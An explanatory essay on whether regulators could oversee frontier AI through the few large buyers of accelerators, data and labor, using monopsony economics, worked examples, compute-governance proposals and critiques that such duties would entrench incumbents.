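# Buyer concentration in AI chips, data and labor as a lever for oversight

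## What it means for a market to have few buyers

Buyer concentration is the share of a market's purchases that its largest buyers make. A few companies buy much of the computing power, licensed data and specialized labor that go into frontier AI, the most capable AI models at any given time. To oversee those models, a regulator might require each large buyer to report what it orders, where the goods end up and who uses them, and leave the many smaller suppliers and customers alone. The large buyers would then be a chokepoint, a point that most of an activity must pass through and where someone can observe, price or stop it.

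Two open questions are whether a regulator can watch the purchases instead of the whole industry, and whether duties on large buyers would cause entrenchment, a rise in the barriers that protect today's leading firms from rivals. Some people would regulate through the large buyers as they are, while others see those buyers' dominance as the problem. There is also a case for placing the duties on sellers instead, especially chip makers.

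Few authors have written about the buying side of AI. Most of the relevant economics comes from the study of labor markets, where the buyer is an employer and the price is a wage. Applying it to chips or data extends it beyond that setting, and it fits some inputs better than others.

### From chip makers to frontier developers

The supply chain begins with accelerators, chips designed for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia designs the best-known ones and pays other firms, chiefly the Taiwanese company TSMC, to manufacture them. Its main customers are companies that fill data centers with accelerators. The largest, often called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Newer cloud companies called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, mainly rent accelerators out. The frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are next in the chain.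 OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on rented computing power, while Google and Meta train models largely in their own data centers.

One company can be a buyer at one link in the supply chain and a seller at the next. Microsoft buys accelerators from Nvidia and rents computing power to OpenAI, so a rule on chip purchases would apply to Microsoft but not to OpenAI unless it also covered rentals. Google designs some of its own accelerators, and outsiders can't count those by tracking sales of finished chips.

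Developers also pay for data. *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Cong, Luo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes buying raw data sets from buying labels, the answers or categories that people attach to data so that a model can learn from them. Publishers and other owners license raw data. Labels come from data workers, who are paid to label, write or grade training material. Developers often reach these workers through crowdsourcing platforms or contracting firms. Developers directly hire the researchers and engineers who plan training runs, in a labor market with very different pay.

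A chip or an engineer's working week that goes to one buyer cannot go to another, but the owner of a data set can copy it at no extra cost, as Cong and colleagues note. Licensing it to one developer therefore need not leave less for the next, unless the contract is exclusive. The standard theory of buyer power is based on the assumption that each further unit is harder to get. This assumption is natural for labor and often for chips, but doubtful for data that already exists.

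### Why a large buyer holds back

Economists call a market with one buyer a monopsony. Joan Robinson introduced the word in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933) and credited the classicist B. L. Hallward with coining it, according to *Retrospectives* (Thornton, 2004). The Greek literally means something like a single buyer of fish relish (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026, *Monopsony Makes it Big*).

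Any buyer goes on buying until the value of one more unit equals what that unit adds to the total bill. Robinson (1969), in *Monopsony*, a chapter from a later printing of the book, rightly calls this a tautology. It becomes informative once we ask when one more unit adds only its own price to the bill. Robinson gives two cases in which this happens. The buyer may be one among many, so its orders have a negligible effect on the price. Or the sellers may be able to supply more at a constant price, so even a very large order doesn't change it.

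Outside those cases, a buyer that wants more has to pay a higher price for all its units, including those it could have had at the old price. Robinson (1969), in *Monopsonistic Exploitation of Labour*, lists reasons why an employer might have to raise wages to hire more people: it may have to tempt workers away from better-paid occupations, bring them from more distant regions, or overcome their preference for other work. Suppose a company employs 100 engineers at 50 dollars an hour and must pay everyone 51 to attract one more. Hiring that engineer adds 151 dollars an hour to the company's costs, 51 for the new engineer and one more for each of the other 100. The company will not hire an engineer who is worth 120 dollars an hour to it, even though that engineer would work for 51.

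For most of the twentieth century, economists thought monopsony described special settings such as company towns (Kline, 2025, *Labor Market Monopsony*). Seventy years after Robinson, the labor economist Alan Manning asked in *Monopsony in Motion* what happens if an employer cuts wages by one cent. Under perfect competition, every worker would quit at once. In practice, changing jobs takes time and money, so most workers stay. Manning argued that employers therefore have significant power over wages even where there are many of them. *Monopsony in labor markets* (Manning, 2021) reviews the accumulating evidence for this.

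The modern definition follows from Manning's question. Caldwell and colleagues define an employer's monopsony power by the elasticity of the labor supply it faces, and their definition does not include the number of employers. Elasticity here is the percentage by which the quantity offered to a buyer changes when that buyer changes its price by one percent. At an elasticity of 2, an employer that cuts wages by 10 percent loses 20 percent of its workforce. An employer with no monopsony power faces an infinite elasticity, and most published estimates for real employers are in the low single digits.

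### The markdown rule

The elasticity determines how far below its value a buyer will hold the price. Write L for the number of units bought, w(L) for the price at which sellers offer L units, and v(L) for the value of the last unit to the buyer. The total bill is w(L) × L. One more unit adds its own price, w, and it also raises the price of all the others, which adds L × w′(L), where w′(L) is the rise in price per extra unit. The buyer stops when

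v = w + L × w′(L).

Subtracting w from both sides and dividing by w gives

(v − w) / w = L × w′(L) / w = 1 / supply elasticity.

The last step uses the definition of elasticity, which is the reciprocal of the middle expression. The left-hand side is the markdown, the gap between what an input is worth to the buyer and what the buyer pays, as a share of the price paid. In an example from Boal and Ransom's *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*, an employer facing an elasticity of five will choose a gap of one-fifth, or 20 percent, of the wage.

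Estimates in this literature are not always directly comparable, because papers divide by different things. Kline divides the same gap by what the worker adds to revenue rather than the wage, so the rule becomes 1 / (1 + elasticity). At an elasticity of five, this gives about 17 percent instead of 20 percent. At an elasticity of one, it gives 50 percent instead of 100 percent.

### A worked example

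Suppose sellers offer L units of an input at a price of 10 + L/2, so each further unit costs a little more to bring to market. The last unit is worth 70 − L to buyers, a value that falls as they move on to less urgent uses.

When many buyers compete, they bid the price up until it equals the value of the last unit bought. Setting that value, 70 − L, equal to the supply price, 10 + L/2, gives 40 units at a price of 30.

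If a single buyer with the same uses for the input replaces them, its total bill for L units is 10L + L²/2, so one more unit adds 10 + L. It buys until the value of one more unit, 70 − L, equals that added cost, which happens at 30 units. Sellers offer 30 units at a price of 25. The last unit is worth 40 to the buyer, so the markdown is (40 − 25)/25, or 0.6. The rule gives the same markdown. Supply rises by two units for each unit of price, so the elasticity at this point is 2 × 25/30, or 5/3, and its reciprocal is 0.6.

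At a price of 25, the single buyer would like to buy 45 units, but sellers offer only 30. An employer in this position might well complain of a labor shortage. Kline points out that the employer could end the shortage by paying more, but that doing so would be unprofitable.

A price floor can restore purchases to the competitive level. With a legal minimum of 30, the buyer pays 30 for every unit up to the fortieth, so buying more no longer raises the price of the earlier ones. It therefore buys 40 units, as competing buyers would. Boal and Ransom make this argument for a well-placed minimum wage, and add that a floor set too high brings the inefficiency back. In this example, a floor of 45 would cut purchases to 25 units, fewer than with no floor.

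The same model can give a first idea of who would pay for oversight. Economists developed it for wages, so this use is an extension, but the arithmetic is the same. If a regulator requires a check that costs the buyer 12 per unit, the single buyer stops where 70 − L − 12 = 10 + L, which gives 24 units at a price of 22. Sellers receive 3 less per unit than before, and the buyer bears the other 9. If many competing buyers faced the same charge, they would buy 32 units at a price of 26, and sellers would bear 4 of the 12.

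| Case | Units bought | Price to sellers | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing buyers | 40 | 30 | 800 | 400 |
| One buyer | 30 | 25 | 900 | 225 |
| One buyer, price floor of 30 | 40 | 30 | 800 | 400 |
| Many competing buyers, charge of 12 | 32 | 26 | 512 | 256 |
| One buyer, charge of 12 | 24 | 22 | 576 | 144 |

The buyers' gain is the value of the units minus everything the buyers pay, including the charge. The sellers' gain is what they receive minus the least they would have accepted. Replacing competition with one buyer moves money from sellers to the buyer and eliminates 75 of the original 1,200 in total gains, because ten worthwhile units go unsold. The charge also prevents worthwhile trades. Checks on 24 units cost 288, but the single buyer and its sellers together lose 405. The other 117 is the gain they would have made from the trades that no longer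 take place.

The split between 9 and 3 depends on the slopes I chose for the example, so nobody should carry it over to chips.

If sellers could supply any amount at a constant price, the buyer would bear all 12. If the value of further units fell more slowly, sellers would bear more, up to half. A duty with a flat cost, such as running a compliance office for 200 a year however much the company buys, does not change what one more unit adds to the bill. The single buyer would still take 30 units at 25 and would be 200 poorer.

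### Several large buyers

No input to frontier AI has only one buyer. A market with a few large buyers is an oligopsony, and its outcome depends on how the buyers behave towards one another. In the simplest model, the Cournot model, each buyer chooses its quantity while taking the others' purchases as given. The supply elasticity a buyer faces is then the market's elasticity divided by that buyer's share. Caldwell and colleagues present this result but warn that specialists in industrial organization have criticized the model. A buyer with a fifth of the market faces five times the market's elasticity, and its markdown is one-fifth of what a single buyer would choose at the same point on the supply curve.

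If the single buyer in the example is split into five equal buyers, they buy 37.5 units at a price of 28.75, with a markdown of about 13 percent, which is most of the way back to competition. But Boal and Ransom name collusion as the other source of power in an oligopsony. If the five agreed to buy as one, the market would return to 30 units at 25, even though each buyer's share would be the same as before. American baseball before 1976 is an extreme example. There were many teams, but they did not compete for players because a "reserve clause" in players' contracts bound each player to one team. Salaries rose sharply after the clause was gone.

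The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in percent. Five buyers with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent give an HHI of 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. Five equal buyers would give 2,000 and a single buyer 10,000. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, the US antitrust agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800. In a highly concentrated market, the agencies presume that a merger is likely to enhance market power if it adds more than 100 points. A merger of the two smallest buyers in the example would add 300.

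These thresholds come from the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, which the agencies' leaders confirmed in February 2025, as WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reported. Within those guidelines, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 10* explicitly covers buyers and allows the same or analogous tools for their mergers as for mergers of sellers. According to the guideline, weaker competition among buyers can reduce both prices and the volume of purchases, which leaves suppliers with less reason to invest in capacity or innovation. It also rejects the common defense that benefits to the buyers' own customers offset harm to their suppliers.

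### Concentration without power

In the Cournot model, the average markdown, weighted by the buyers' shares, is exactly the HHI divided by 10,000 and then by the market's supply elasticity. For the five unequal buyers, with an HHI of 2,250, a market elasticity of 5/3 gives an average markdown of 13.5 percent. With the same HHI and an elasticity of 10, the average markdown is a little over 2 percent, so the buyers have hardly any influence over the price.

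A high concentration index is therefore at most partial evidence of buyer power, which is a buyer's ability to get lower prices or better terms than it would if buyers competed. Caldwell and colleagues observe that even a very large employer may have little power if its workers see other jobs as close substitutes, and that employers in a market with many employers can have considerable power. Davalos and Ernst (2021), in *How Has Labour Market Power Evolved?*, also caution that concentration alone may not measure power precisely. They mention people whose skills are so specific that only a few jobs exist for them. This describes some AI researchers, although such people may also be so scarce that employers compete hard to hire them. Much also depends on how the market is defined. A company that employs half of all the data workers in a city has little power over their pay if most of them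 could just as easily work in a call center.

A buyer can also have power that doesn't show in the price. In the worked example, the markdown is zero under the floor of 30, but the buyer would push the price back down to 25 if the floor were removed.

A regulator can monitor purchases in a concentrated market even if the buyers have no power over their suppliers. If five companies make 90 percent of the purchases, the regulator can track that 90 percent through their records, whether or not any of the five can move the price. Buyer power matters when the regulator wants buyers to impose something on their suppliers, such as an audit of a data contractor or a tracking feature on a chip, because a supplier with plenty of other customers can refuse.

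### When the seller is strong too

The analysis so far has assumed that sellers take the price as given and decide only how much to offer. That may be reasonable for thousands of data workers, but it describes Nvidia poorly, because Nvidia sets prices, decides whose orders to fill first and has far more customers than the hyperscalers alone.

Economists call a market with one seller and one buyer a bilateral monopoly. With the same numbers as in the example, 10 + L/2 is now the single seller's cost of producing the last unit. If the buyer could dictate the price, the two would trade 30 units at 25, as before. If the seller could dictate it, they would trade 24 units at 46. Trading 40 units would produce the largest joint gain, 1,200, so two companies that negotiate price and quantity together have a reason to agree on 40 and bargain over the price. At that quantity, the seller breaks even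 at an average price of 20 and the buyer at 50. Supply and demand do not determine where the price falls between 20 and 50.

That depends on bargaining, and largely on what each side could do without a deal. A chip maker with a queue of other customers can hold out for a higher price. If a cloud company can design its own accelerators, it can push for a lower one, even if it ends up using few of them, because the threat strengthens its position. A chip shortage doesn't show which side has more bargaining power. Buyers can cause one by holding the price down, as in the worked example, but so can a seller that can't expand quickly or prefers to ration its output.

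The two companies also bargain over who bears the cost of oversight. A charge of 12 per unit would lower the best joint outcome from 40 units to 32 and the joint gain from 1,200 to 768. The elasticity rule no longer determines how the companies divide that loss of 432, and the company that formally owes the charge may recover much of it through the price. They also might not reach the best joint outcome. Kline discusses models in which each side knows its own position but must guess the other's. If the buyer understates what the goods are worth to it and the seller overstates its costs, they can lose a deal that would have benefited both.

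## The case for overseeing AI through its largest buyers

The case for regulating AI through its largest buyers rests more on the traces that large orders of accelerators leave than on the buyers' power to bargain over price. A regulator that knows who holds the computing power for a frontier model knows whom to question about it. Most of the supporting arguments were made about sellers of computing power or AI developers, so each takes an extra step to apply to buyers.

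### How the inputs compare

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares computing power, or compute, with data, algorithms and talent to determine which input governments can best use to oversee AI. It compares them on four properties. An input is detectable if outsiders can notice its large-scale use, excludable if someone can keep a particular user from having it, and quantifiable if people can measure and report how much of it a user has. Its supply chain is concentrated if a few companies control the steps that produce it.

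| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are broad judgments, but compute rates highly for mostly physical reasons. Sastry and colleagues mention an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, which would draw more than 25 megawatts even without cooling. A site like that needs permits and a power connection, and whoever holds the chips can cut a user off. By contrast, anyone can easily copy a published data set or algorithm, and nobody can recall the copies. Talent is hard to count because measures such as citations are poor guides to what a researcher can do. Civil liberties also rightly limit how far a government can track or direct people's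 work.

The low and medium ratings are a problem for anyone who hopes to oversee data and labor in the same way as chips. For data, the concentration rating describes suppliers, and data can come from countless sources while only a few customers pay for it on a large scale. But the low detectability rating remains a problem, because a developer makes no purchase when it scrapes a website and no second purchase when it reuses a licensed data set.

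I think a regulator doesn't need control over every input. If nobody can train a frontier model without tens of thousands of accelerators, then tracking the accelerators is enough to find every such model, whatever data and staff went into it.

This reply doesn't cover small specialized models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues make this comparison in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the larger paper. They also note that several of the larger paper's co-authors worked at OpenAI, and they call suspicion of bias on that account "healthy".

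### From few sellers to few buyers

The high concentration rating for compute is based mainly on how few sellers there are. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center graphics chips. Having few sellers doesn't mean there are few buyers. But Sastry and colleagues also describe cloud computing as dominated by a few large providers, and these are buyers, since they purchase the accelerators they rent out.

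When a regulator needs records, buyer concentration helps in the same way as seller concentration, because a few buyers' books can cover most of the market.

Oversight through the largest buyers is easier to evade than oversight through chip manufacturing. If TSMC turns away a chip designer, the designer has almost no alternative, because the machines needed to make its chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But a developer can try another cloud company if one refuses it, and a new company with enough money can start ordering accelerators, as the neoclouds did.

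A list of today's five largest buyers would therefore go out of date much faster than a list of chip makers. A safer rule would impose the duties on any company that acquires more than a set amount of computing power. Because buying is concentrated, few companies would exceed the threshold, so the rule would be easy to administer. The regulator would still have to add up orders that one owner splits among several subsidiaries. Sastry and colleagues also warn that training spread over many data centers would be harder to detect if it became practical. Small buyers would then matter too, and the case for watching only the large ones would be much weaker.

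### From a purchase to a safety duty

If a cloud company orders 20,000 accelerators, a regulator can require it to report the order, and can check the report against the seller's deliveries or the site's power connection. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry in which chip makers and resellers would record every transfer. The buyer can add what the seller may not know, such as where the chips are running and their combined computing power. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required such reports from companies that acquired large clusters.

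Matching the chips to a use is harder. Most AI development takes place on rented chips, so a regulator who knows the owner still knows little about how the chips are being used. Sastry and colleagues accept this and suggest that cloud companies carry out "know your customer" checks and report large-scale use. Heim and colleagues would limit the checks to customers who directly buy large amounts of computing power for AI, so ordinary consumers would lose almost no privacy.

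Cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour, so they already have a record of roughly how much computing each customer uses. Heim and colleagues give 10²⁶ operations as an example of a regulatory threshold. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. At 40 percent of that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for about 145 days. A customer billed for a tenth of those hours is very unlikely to have crossed the threshold using that provider alone. But it might have rented from ten providers, which is a good reason to have all of them report to one regulator.

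A provider can often tell whether a cluster is training a model or serving one to the public without reading the customer's data, because serving requires constant internet traffic, while training typically uses data stored on site. Learning more about the workload is difficult because chips receive only very low-level instructions, and the workload may contain private or commercially sensitive information. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues still described many of the more ambitious methods as immature. One idea was a cryptographic log that a developer could show to an inspector.

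Even a perfect log of computing time would not let a regulator distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size. The regulator can use purchase and rental records to identify which companies to ask for safety tests, but somebody still has to run the tests and judge the results.

The regulator can then make access conditional, for example by requiring a cloud company to stop renting large clusters to any developer that has not passed a safety audit or secured its models against theft. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats cloud companies as intermediaries of this kind and examines whether they could feasibly provide security, keep records, verify customers' identities, classify workloads and account for the computing power used. Cloud companies could not cut off Google or Meta, which mostly use their own data centers, so regulators would have to attach the conditions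 to their chip purchases or impose them on the developers directly.

### Buyers as gatekeepers

Lawyers have long debated when one private party should answer for another's conduct. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) analyzes liability for people who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Kraakman's examples of third-party liability more broadly include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Enlisting such people makes them what he calls "de facto cops on the beat" and raises the same questions of practicality and cost as any other form of law enforcement.

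His definition suggests that gatekeeping will work when the gatekeeper can notice the misconduct and the wrongdoer needs its cooperation and can't get the same thing elsewhere. A cloud company can notice misconduct fairly well, at least in very large training runs. Whether the developer can go elsewhere depends on how many other companies have 20,000 accelerators to rent out. Buyer concentration helps most with this condition, because if a few companies have bought most of the accelerators and all of them have the same duty, a developer that one of them refuses has few others to try.

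The case is weaker on incentives. Vipra and Korinek (2023) record in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that by 2023 Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and Alphabet in Anthropic. A cloud company that turns away a customer it has invested in loses both rental income and some of the value of its investment, so liability would have to cost it more than that to change its behavior. A company that trains frontier models on its own chips is not a third party, so Kraakman's theory gives no reason to expect it to police itself.

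Large buyers can also impose conditions on their own suppliers. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article, describes rules that require firms to include inspection rights in their contracts with third parties, and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. For instance, a developer might have to reserve the right to audit the companies that supply its data workers. This gives regulators with small staffs more inspectors, though the article warns that a badly designed scheme gives private firms broad authority without accountability.

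One buyer may be unable to insist on such terms, but if the law requires all the large buyers to insist on them, a supplier that refuses stands to lose far more sales. If those buyers account for 80 percent of a contractor's sales, the contractor has to accept the audit or try to survive on the other 20 percent.

### Who can afford the duties

Buyer power gives a firm extra money that it could spend on compliance. In the previous section's example, the single buyer gained 900 and could easily pay 200 for a compliance office. If 40 small buyers shared the competitive gain of 800, each would have 20, and none could afford such an office. This difference is also why some people complain that these duties would entrench the largest firms.

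Large companies may also be easier to deter. *The Challenge of Holding Big Business Accountable* notes that many theoretical and empirical analyses support this view. Large corporations have more to lose in court and in reputation, and their visibility makes outsiders more likely to detect misconduct. The article also examines how far big business is ungovernable, so the question remains open.

Firms that can afford safety don't necessarily spend their money on it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses when the number of firms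 passes a critical level. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that when there are few firms, extra resources may make the outcome safer because each firm can pursue both speed and safety.

Vipra and Korinek are less optimistic about rich incumbents. They argue that a few firms earning monopoly profits could build more powerful models sooner, and could grow even faster by using monopsony power over the suppliers of chips and talent. That seems right to me as long as nothing obliges the firms to spend those profits on safety, which is a reason to impose duties on firms with buyer power rather than rely on their goodwill.

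### Would fewer competitors be more careful?

The last argument is that a market with few competitors may be inherently safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this argument, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

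A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e, between 0 and 1, measures the enmity between teams. When µ is large, the winner depends mainly on skill, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, not even its own. If all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's success. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Setting ε × s × e/µ equal to ε/n gives

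s = µ / (e × n),

or full safety if the right-hand side is above 1. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. With many rivals a team probably wouldn't have won anyway, so the danger of its own AI has less weight in its decision.

The result changes with what the teams know. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. With e at 0.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

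| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| All capabilities | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

The argument for fewer teams fails in the middle row when µ is 6, because five teams are safer than two there. Only low-capability teams cut corners in that case, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when there are five teams.

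The top row is the safest in every column, so in this model information about capabilities adds danger. A reporting scheme would therefore add danger if rivals could read the reports, but not if the reports went confidentially to a regulator, because the teams would learn nothing new. Other kinds of information can help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that two firms that can immediately see each other stop will not develop the technology past a certain limit. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing.

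Newer work mostly supports the link between having more competing labs and faster development. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated an illustrative case in which labs choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. When the number of labs rises from two to three, that share rises from 11 to 50 percent and the risk of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 percent. Gan took the 75 percent figure from another group's scenario rather than estimating it. If each additional lab instead adds a fixed risk of its own, the share can fall as more labs join, although total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

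Even two firms may race to develop AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop it while safety research advances at its own pace. In one version of the model, racing at full speed remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

The competitors in all these models are developers, and a market with five large chip buyers can have fifty developers renting chips from them. Buyer concentration reduces the number of competitors in the race only if it keeps some of those developers from building frontier AI, which is what critics of entrenchment object to.

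Gan's results suggest another use for the large buyers that doesn't require reducing the number of developers. If audits led all three labs to raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent, because the labs would offset part of the gain by racing faster. With the same safety share and a common limit on capability research, the risk would be 4.1 percent. To enforce such a limit, someone would have to measure how each lab uses its computing power. They could start with cloud companies' billing records, though these would not separate capability research from safety research.

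## The case that this would entrench the largest firms

Critics fear that duties on the largest buyers would entrench those companies, partly because smaller firms couldn't afford to comply. A regulator that relies on five companies' records may also come to see the industry as those five do. A regulator could avoid some of these effects by writing the rule carefully, but others would follow from relying on a few large firms at all.

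### The antimonopoly position

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, see concentration itself as something to govern. They divide the AI industry into four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and argue that a few firms control the layers on which thousands of applications depend. By "antimonopoly" they mean policies that address the economic, political and social drawbacks of monopolies and oligopolies. Antitrust law is one such policy, but they think it works too slowly because an agency has to bring a case against each firm after the harm has happened. US courts have also made many of these cases hard to win. To shape the market in advance, they would add rules taken from the law of railroads, telephone networks and other utilities.

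Narechania and Sitaraman describe harms that go well beyond high prices. A cloud company that also sells applications can favor its own over its customers', and a failure at one of the few providers can stop many services at once. Large firms also use their wealth to influence tax and labor law, as well as the rules for their own industry. Narechania and Sitaraman attribute some faults in AI products partly to market structure. If one company controls the data needed for cancer-diagnosis software, for instance, it has little reason to make its software more accurate.

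This argument is mostly about the firms as sellers, but it also applies to them as buyers because the dominant cloud companies are among the largest buyers of accelerators.

The antimonopoly position doesn't rule out using chokepoints. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that liability for what customers do could push cloud and model companies to screen them, though they concede in a footnote that such duties might raise barriers to entry. They object to regulating the firms' conduct without also addressing the firms' dominance.

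Vipra and Korinek take a similar view. They accept that a small number of developers is easier to monitor, but they expect a concentrated industry to be better at weakening the rules. They would therefore hold leading developers to safety standards, perhaps through licenses, while keeping the market open to challengers. Where the standards increase concentration, they want antitrust authorities to compensate. Those authorities may struggle to do so if they act as slowly as Narechania and Sitaraman say.

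More recently, *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) used "chokepoint" for places where incumbents, rather than regulators, can stop others: computing resources, data, models and product distribution. Corrigan worries most about lost inventions. AT&T, the former US telephone monopoly, invented an answering machine and kept it off the market for fear of hurting its main business. Corrigan also cites evidence that too much competition can reduce innovation, and so argues for a market that newcomers can enter, not for as many firms as possible.

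Both works warn against waiting to regulate. Narechania and Sitaraman describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which a government knows too little to regulate a technology when it is new, and by the time the government understands it, the industry is too powerful to regulate. Buyer duties could present the same problem, because by the time anyone can measure whether they have entrenched the largest firms, those firms may be strong enough to keep the duties in place.

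### Fixed costs

Vipra and Korinek expect AI regulation to favor large firms because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a rule required secure record-keeping, legal staff and outside audits that cost $20 million a year whatever the company's size, complying would take 0.02 percent of a $100 billion budget and 40 percent of a $50 million one.

The problem is smaller for duties that grow with the company. A charge of 0.02 percent of spending would cost the large company the same 20 million dollars and the small one 10,000. Vipra and Korinek propose a similar rule that would require developers of frontier models to invest proportionally in safety research, much as banks must hold capital against their risks.

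Some duties are harder to scale down for small firms than others. The work of reporting chip purchases probably grows with the number of orders, so a small buyer would have little to do. Protecting a model from theft is closer to a fixed cost, because a thief needs only one copy, whatever the developer's size. A regulator can't reduce that duty for a small developer without accepting weaker security.

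### Rules that cost rivals more

A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out that higher costs can help a firm if its competitors' costs rise by more. The firm can gain immediately, even if no rival closes, whereas a firm that sells at a loss to drive rivals out loses money now in the hope of earning it back.

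Suppose a large AI company has 20 million subscribers who each pay $50 a year and cost $40 to serve, for a profit of $200 million. Its smaller rivals have 4 million subscribers each and break even at $50. A new rule then costs every company $20 million a year, which is $1 per subscriber for the large company and $5 for each rival. If the rivals have to raise their price to $55 to survive, the large company can do the same. Its profit rises to $280 million if it keeps all its subscribers, and would still rise slightly if it lost a quarter of them.

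The result reverses if the rule covers only the large company. It pays the 20 million, its rivals pay nothing, and the price stays at 50 dollars. A duty that applies only to the largest buyers is therefore a poor way to raise rivals' costs. A company that wanted to use regulation for that purpose would lobby for a low threshold or none, and outsiders can watch for such lobbying.

The evidence on lobbying is suggestive. Vipra and Korinek note that the heads of Google and OpenAI both called for more AI regulation in 2023, and that Google's chief executive cited Europe's privacy law as a template. *Regulating Large Language Models* (Friedl and Nicholas 2024) reports on a July 2023 discussion among 27 scholars and digital rights advocates. Several of them suspected incumbents of trying to raise regulatory costs to keep others out, and some wanted any regulation to include measures against monopolization.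 But a company that sincerely feared its own technology would ask for many of the same rules. Vipra and Korinek also report that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate the companies that build on general-purpose models instead of the companies that supply them. This is more telling, because it would have moved the cost onto their customers.

### Buying more than a firm needs

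The single buyer in the first section's example held the price down by buying too little. A large buyer can also buy more than it can use, so that its rivals pay more or go without.

The US Supreme Court considered this tactic in *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007). Ross-Simmons, a sawmill in the Pacific Northwest, accused its much larger competitor Weyerhaeuser of bidding up the price of alder logs until the sawmill had to close. Weyerhaeuser bought about 65 percent of the region's alder logs. A jury sided with the sawmill, but the Court unanimously set the judgment aside. It held that a plaintiff must prove the high bids pushed the buyer's costs above its revenue from the finished product. The plaintiff must also show a dangerous probability that the buyer would recover its losses later by paying suppliers less once its rivals were gone.

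Overbuying accelerators to keep them from rivals would work best during a shortage, when chip makers can't quickly replace the chips that one company leaves in storage. According to Friedl and Nicholas, participants at the 2023 meeting observed that a handful of companies held a large share of the most efficient chips and some were bundling access to them with other services to lock customers in. These observations don't show that anyone bought chips for this purpose, since a company that expects to grow quickly also has good reasons to order early.

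The Supreme Court's test would also be awkward to apply. Vipra and Korinek described several free chatbots in 2023 as clear cases of selling below cost, so proof that an AI company was losing money would do little to show why it bought so many chips. The company could recover its losses through cheap chips later only if Nvidia accepted lower prices, and Nvidia is in a far stronger position than the alder sellers in the Court's case.

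Reporting duties on large buyers would make overbuying easier to catch. A regulator could compare the number of accelerators a company had bought with the electricity its data centers used and notice a large idle stock, which a rival that had only lost out on the chips could not do.

### A regulator with few sources

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, partly to control the entry of new firms. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He argued that industries can win such rules because each firm gains a lot from a favorable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to organize against it.

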